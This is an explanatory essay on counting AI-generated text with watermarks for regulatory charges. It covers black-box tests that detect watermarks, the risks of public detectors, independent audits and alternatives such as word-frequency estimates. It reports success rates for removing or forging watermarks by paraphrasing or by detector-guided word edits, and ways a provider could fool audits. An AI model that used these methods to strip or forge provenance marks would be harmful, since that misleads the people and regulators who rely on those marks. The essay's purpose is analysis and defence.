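A charge or public ranking based on detected text would bring the disadvantage back in a form that the AI Act doesn't address. In the example, the provider with 95% coverage could reduce its detected documents by 84% by cutting its coverage to the other's 15%, without generating any less text. It might not have to break the law, since it could keep the mark on in Europe and turn it off elsewhere. A regulator could counter this by dividing each count by the provider's coverage, so that marking less text wouldn't lower the result. But the provider would then have a reason to overstate its coverage, because that would lower the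 corrected estimate.

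## How could the count be checked, and do other measures do better?

A provider whose payments depended on its count would control almost everything that determines that count. It holds the key, sets the detector's threshold, decides which products carry the mark and reports its own coverage. It could also weaken the mark slightly, which would lower its count without users noticing. *Watermarks Without Verification* argues that the real governance failure is that outsiders can't check providers' claims about their watermarks.

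Outsiders can check a few things, such as whether Claude's text contains hidden characters and how many tokens a request used. But only the provider can supply matched outputs with and without the mark, or a detector that returns a score. Checking key management would require an independent auditor, and no accredited body exists to do it. If a provider gave some large customers their own keys, a detector with the main key would miss all of those customers' text, and no outside test could show why.

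Publishing a watermarking method helps outsiders check it, but results for the method can be a poor guide to how a product performs. Because OpenAI described textGrain, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee could work out how its mark fades in predictable text. *Watermarks Without Verification* reports running the public SynthID-Text code on two open models and detecting the mark in only 39% of 200-token prose passages, at a false positive rate of 1%. Sander and colleagues had detected it in 92% of 200-token answers from a different model, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%.

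The models, prompts, settings and scoring methods all differed, and any of them could explain the gap. Correcting a count with the wrong one of these rates would make it wrong by a factor of more than two. For code, the same test did little better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

### Testing for a mark without the key

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces three tests for whether a model's output carries any watermark. The tester only has to send prompts and read the answers.

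The first test looks for a green list. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence such as "I bought 7 7 7" with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester varies the verb at the start and the repeated digit at the end, and collects 100 answers for each combination. An unmarked model may prefer one fruit, but the digit shouldn't affect that preference much. If the preference changes with the digit in the same way for every verb, the model probably has a green list. To rule out chance, software shuffles the results among the combinations 10,000 times and counts how often an equally strong pattern appears.

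The second test is for schemes that store a fixed sequence of keyed numbers and start at a random point in it for each answer. A sequence with 256 starting points allows at most 256 different answers to the same prompt. The tester sends "This is the story of" 1,000 times and compares the first 50 tokens of each answer. An unmarked model should give 1,000 different openings, but a model with 256 starting points would give only about 251, and one with 2,048 would give about 791.

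The third test detects schemes that leave out the mark when a window of tokens recurs. The tester has the model repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. After the first request, the string is in the software's memory, so the model chooses without the mark. Once that memory clears, the model chooses with the mark again. If the odds of each fruit differ between the two cases, the model is marked.

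At GPT-4o's prices in November 2024, the three tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively. On seven open models, each test typically indicated a watermark only when the model carried the kind it was designed for. However, the green-list test missed two of the eight settings tried on one model, Qwen2-7B. It also detected SynthID-Text on an open Google model, because SynthID-Text, like a green-list watermark, uses the key and the preceding tokens to make some words more likely. But to detect SynthID-Text, the tester has to know the exact length of the window of preceding tokens, and estimating that can take thousands more queries.

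Gloaguen and colleagues found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but those tests predate the marks that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. They also found no sign of SynthID-Text in Gemini 1.5 Flash through the API. That result is consistent with Google DeepMind's announcement, which covered only Gemini's website and app. Repeating the test on current models could show whether Google's API now marks text.

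Outsiders could check other claims about coverage in the same way, by testing each product from several countries and at several temperatures. These tests are much better at showing that a mark exists than how much text carries it. When the researchers turned the mark off for every second query, the green-list test still detected it. A provider could therefore leave half its answers unmarked and still test positive.

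Negative results aren't conclusive either. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version of the Gumbel-max rule that switches off after predictable text, and this watermark became harder to find with their tests faster than it became harder to detect with the key. A provider that wanted to cheat could also recognise the tests' odd prompts about digits and fruit and watermark only its answers to them.

### Should everyone be able to run the detector?

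Public detectors would let anyone check a provider's results, but they could also help people remove or forge its mark. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much the detectors would help attackers in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* The table gives the attackers' success rates against a Gumbel-max mark with two keys, both public. The detectors had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Attackers trying to remove the mark started from marked answers averaging 360 tokens, and those trying to forge it started from human answers averaging 220 tokens.

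| Attack | No access to a detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector scores every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mark by paraphrasing | 82% | 93% | 99.5% |
| Remove it by changing 10% of the words | 7% | 8% | 98% |
| Forge it by paraphrasing | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Forge it by changing 10% of the words | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48% |

Keeping the detector secret gives little protection against removal, because a simple paraphrase removes the mark from most texts anyway. With a yes-or-no detector, an attacker mainly learns when to stop editing, and so makes fewer changes. Scores for every token are far more dangerous, because they show which words to replace. One score for the whole text is almost as revealing, because the attacker can change a word and see whether the score rises or falls.

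Since pooling short posts requires scores, a reasonable compromise would be to give the public yes-or-no answers and only approved auditors the scores. Even the yes-or-no answers would need a query limit. Otherwise, a forger could keep submitting unmarked texts and publish the one in a thousand that passes by chance. At that rate, collecting the 102,000 pages from the earlier forgery example would take about 100 million queries.

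A limit strict enough to prevent that would also prevent most people from running a large count themselves. But if an auditor published a sample of the documents it tested, along with the verdicts, anyone could check some of them with the public detector. They would have to interpret the results carefully. *DHMark* (2026), which proposes a mark that anyone can verify with a public key, points out that a positive result doesn't mean that the provider's model wrote the whole document.

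Milis and colleagues suggest that a provider publish a detector for only half of its watermark. Meta's TextSeal picks one of two keys at random for each token, so the provider could release a detector for one key and keep the other private. Genuine text should score about equally well on both keys, whereas a forger who relies on the public detector raises only the public score.

To test for this imbalance, the provider adds up the differences between the two scores at each token. Software then randomly flips the sign of each difference, many times, to measure how often chance alone gives a total as large. In the experiments, the strongest forgeries passed the public detector almost every time, but the private tests caught most of them.

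A more careful forger, who stopped before the imbalance became obvious, changed up to 20% of the words and got 45% of the texts past both private tests. That experiment assumed a public detector that scores every token. A detector that only answers yes or no would be much safer. Milis and colleagues conclude that detection could be public because the added risk is limited. The evidence supports this for yes-or-no answers, although it comes from Meta's own experiments on open models. If money depended on the count, the official figure should still come from both keys.

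OpenAI also said in 2024 that text watermarks could disproportionately affect some groups, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. For example, people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language might face stigma if others could test their text, but not if an auditor published only totals.

### What a credible audit would need

An independent laboratory could hold the keys and run the detectors itself, so that the provider couldn't change the threshold or see which documents were in the sample. The laboratory would need every key in use, including any made for particular customers, and every old key. Phan and colleagues point out that after a provider changes its key, a detector can't recognise older text without the previous key. If the keys leaked, anyone who obtained them could forge every provider's mark.

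Providers that refuse to share their keys might use zero-knowledge proofs, which Phan and colleagues describe as a recent research direction. Such a proof can show, without revealing the key, that the provider ran the detector correctly. It would stop a provider from changing the detector's result for a document, but it wouldn't show whether the provider had watermarked the text properly.

The auditor can test that by buying text. It would open ordinary accounts, generate the kinds of text that customers publish, have people edit it in typical ways and run the detector on it. Let *r* be the share of this purchased text that the detector flags, *F* the flagged share of the collection and *f* the false positive rate. The provider's share is then

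*s* = (*F* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This is the earlier correction, except that the auditor doesn't need separate figures for coverage and detection, because *r* already includes the effects of both.

It also leaves a provider with much less to gain from weakening its mark. In the earlier example, the provider wrote 2% of the collection, the false positive rate was 1%, and the detector flagged 80% of the provider's text and 2.58% of the collection. If the provider weakens its mark until the detector flags only 40% of the purchased text, the flagged share of the collection falls to 1.78%, but the estimate of the provider's share is still (1.78% − 1%) / (40% − 1%) = 2%.

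Weakening the mark makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 documents, the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.34 percentage points. If the detector flagged only 5% of the purchased text, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, larger than the share itself. A regulator would therefore also have to set a minimum value for *r*.

The purchased text must resemble what customers publish. If the auditor bought mostly chatbot answers but customers published text from an unmarked API, *r* would be too high and the estimated share too low. The auditor would also have to hide its identity, or a provider could give the auditor's accounts a stronger mark.

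The auditor should measure the false positive rate on human writing that the provider hasn't seen, and publish both error rates for each length, genre and language, along with the number of texts used to measure each one. *Watermarks Without Verification* also recommends that providers disclose whether they turn the watermark off when the next token is predictable, and how much of their output that affects. The paper argues that publishing these settings wouldn't make the watermark easier to remove, because the attacks that work don't rely on them.

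A shared protocol would make the results comparable. Article 50(7) of the AI Act lets the European Commission impose binding common rules if the code of practice proves inadequate, but according to *Watermarks Without Verification*, this had not yet produced a protocol specific enough to run. The paper also calls for a common way to submit a text to every provider's detector and get back a score with stated error rates. Providers could agree on this method without sharing their keys or using the same watermarking scheme.

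### Four other ways to measure synthetic text

Even a well-audited watermark count misses text from open-weight models and from providers that don't mark their output. Other measures cover some of that text, but most can't attribute it to a provider.

| Measure | What it counts | Does it separate providers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark count | Marked text in a collection | Yes | Missing or damaged marks |
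| Token totals | Everything a provider's models generate | Yes | Includes text that nobody publishes |
| Search of stored outputs | Text that resembles a provider's past answers | Yes, if the match is distinctive | Chance matches and missing records |
| Style classifier | Documents that look machine-written | Usually not | Errors vary with the writer, subject and model |
| Word frequencies | The machine-written part of a whole collection | Usually not | Word habits change |

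### Providers' own token totals

Providers already record tokens for billing, so they could produce a total with little extra work. The total includes short answers, code and mathematics, which watermark detectors often miss, and editing or translating the text afterwards doesn't reduce it. Auditors could compare the total with sales records or, as Irwin and colleagues proposed, with the cloud company's log.

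A token total is a poor measure of published text. Suppose one provider generates 10 trillion tokens a month and its customers publish 1% of them, while another generates 2 trillion and its customers publish 10%. The first provider generates five times as much text, but the second accounts for twice as much published text. Totals may also include a model's hidden reasoning, drafts that users reject and copies of text that users supplied.

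Token totals are clearly better than watermarks as the basis for a tax on the amount of work AI does, because they include private answers and computer code, which are part of that work. But they are a poor basis for a charge on crowding, because they include private text and count a generated page only once, however many times someone posts it.

### Searching stored outputs

A provider could also keep a record of everything its models write and search it for text that resembles a given document. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing. A paraphrase changes the words that carry a watermark but keeps most of the meaning, so a search by meaning may still find the original answer. The method also works without a watermark.

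The storage is manageable for a large company. If its models write a billion answers a day, averaging 3 kilobytes each, a year's text takes up about 1.1 million gigabytes. Chance matches are a greater technical problem, because they become more common as the archive grows. Suppose a human document has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any particular stored answer. After a year, the archive would hold 365 billion answers, and the document would have about a 31% chance of matching at least one.

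A stricter standard for matches would reduce these errors but miss more paraphrases. Short and factual texts are hard to attribute because many people and models express the same facts in similar ways. If ChatGPT and Claude have both explained how to descale a kettle, a search by meaning may match the same web page to both. A watermark has a clear advantage here because it depends on a key that only one provider uses.

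Privacy is the strongest objection to the archive. It would include medical questions, legal drafts and company secrets, most of which nobody publishes. A provider could store numerical summaries of the answers instead, but a summary detailed enough to match a paraphrase may also reveal the subject. The archive would also lack any text that users had deleted or that a customer's contract forbade the provider to keep.

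The provider would also run the search, so it could lower its count by leaving out answers. An auditor could test for this with purchased text, as it would test a watermark. For counting, stored outputs therefore seem most useful as an occasional check on a small sample, especially when the text is heavily paraphrased.

### Classifiers that recognise style

Classifiers such as Pangram look for features that distinguish machine writing from human writing. They work without a key or a provider's help, and they can flag text from open-weight models. They generally report whether a text looks machine-written, but not which company's model wrote it.

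Older classifiers performed badly. OpenAI withdrew its own in July 2023 because of low accuracy. Liang also tested his seven detectors on college admission essays by ChatGPT-3.5. Detection rates were as high as 100% at first, but fell to at most 13% after he asked the model to rewrite the essays in literary language. False alarms on essays by non-native speakers also became less common after he had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary.

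Those experiments used an old model, so their error rates don't apply to current classifiers. But a classifier still has to be retested whenever models or writers change their style, and an error rate measured on news articles may be wrong for hotel reviews.

Some classifiers are too inaccurate even for counting. Three that Liang tested (RADAR, Deepfake and DetectGPT) gave almost the same estimate for a collection of peer reviews, whatever proportion of it was machine-written. Correcting for errors can't fix their estimates, because they flag human and machine text at nearly the same rate.

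### Estimates from word frequencies

Liang used language models' preference for certain words, which avoided the need to judge individual documents. In peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, a sentence was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable", 11.2 times as likely to contain "intricate" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous".

To turn such changes into a share, suppose that a word appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 2% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 0.48% of the sentences in a collection, the machine-written share is

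(0.48% − 0.1%) / (2% − 0.1%) = 20%

Liang's method combines the evidence from many words. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a sentence's words in human writing and *Q*(*x*) their probability in machine writing. The software finds the share α that makes the whole collection most likely, which means maximising

Σ log[(1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)]

over all its sentences. It learns *P* from writing that predates ChatGPT and *Q* from text that a model generates for the same purpose.

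On mixtures of human and machine-written text in known proportions, the method's errors were below 3.3 percentage points for corporate press releases and below 2.4 for peer reviews. It worked better with adjectives than with adverbs, verbs or nouns. Estimates for single sentences were slightly more accurate than estimates for whole documents, which tended to be too high.

When he applied the method to real reviews, the estimated share was close to zero before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards at the machine-learning conferences. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise. He found that proofreading with ChatGPT couldn't by itself explain the increase at the conferences. He also found signs of growing use in scientific papers, consumer complaints, job postings and United Nations press releases.

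This method suits questions about the total amount of synthetic text. It can use short posts, text from models that don't watermark their output, and text published before watermarks existed. It can also count text that a person drafted and a model reworded, although the result depends on how much the model changed.

An error of 2.4 points matters little when a quarter of the text is machine-written, but it could hide a provider with a 2% share. The method could separate providers only if their models had clearly different patterns of word use that stayed stable long enough to measure. Estimates of provider shares would also be unreliable if people imitated the models or asked one model to copy another's style.

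Word habits change over time. If people pick up "meticulous" from chatbots, an old human baseline will make the estimate too high. If a new model stops overusing the word, old machine-written samples will make it too low. Researchers would need fresh samples of both human and machine writing, but it is increasingly hard to be sure that recent writing is entirely human.

### Where watermark counts add something

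Watermarks could help to calibrate a classifier, because they identify machine-written text that people have really published. Suppose an auditor finds 2,000 reviews on a site that pass a very strict watermark test, and a classifier flags 1,700 of them. Its detection rate on those reviews is 85%. If the classifier flags 2% of the reviews written before chatbots existed and 27% of current reviews, the corrected total is

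(27% − 2%) / (85% − 2%) = 30%

If the classifier estimates that 30% of the reviews are synthetic, and properly corrected watermark counts put three providers' shares at 12%, 5% and 3%, the remaining 10% came from other providers or open-weight models. Estimating that remainder requires the classifier's total, and dividing the other 20% among the three providers requires their watermarks.

The calibration is imperfect because reviews that pass a strict watermark test tend to be long and lightly edited, which may also make them easier for the classifier to recognise. If the classifier actually detects 70% of all machine-written reviews, the total is about 37% and the remainder is 17%. The auditor could reduce this error by comparing reviews of similar length and by having people edit some of the purchased texts.

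Comparing the measures over time could also expose evasion. If the watermark count fell by half after a charge took effect but the word-frequency estimate stayed the same, publishers probably switched to unmarked models or started removing the marks. If both fell, they might have published less synthetic text. But a new model that uses different words could also lower the word-frequency estimate, so the auditor would have to update the machine-written samples before drawing that conclusion.
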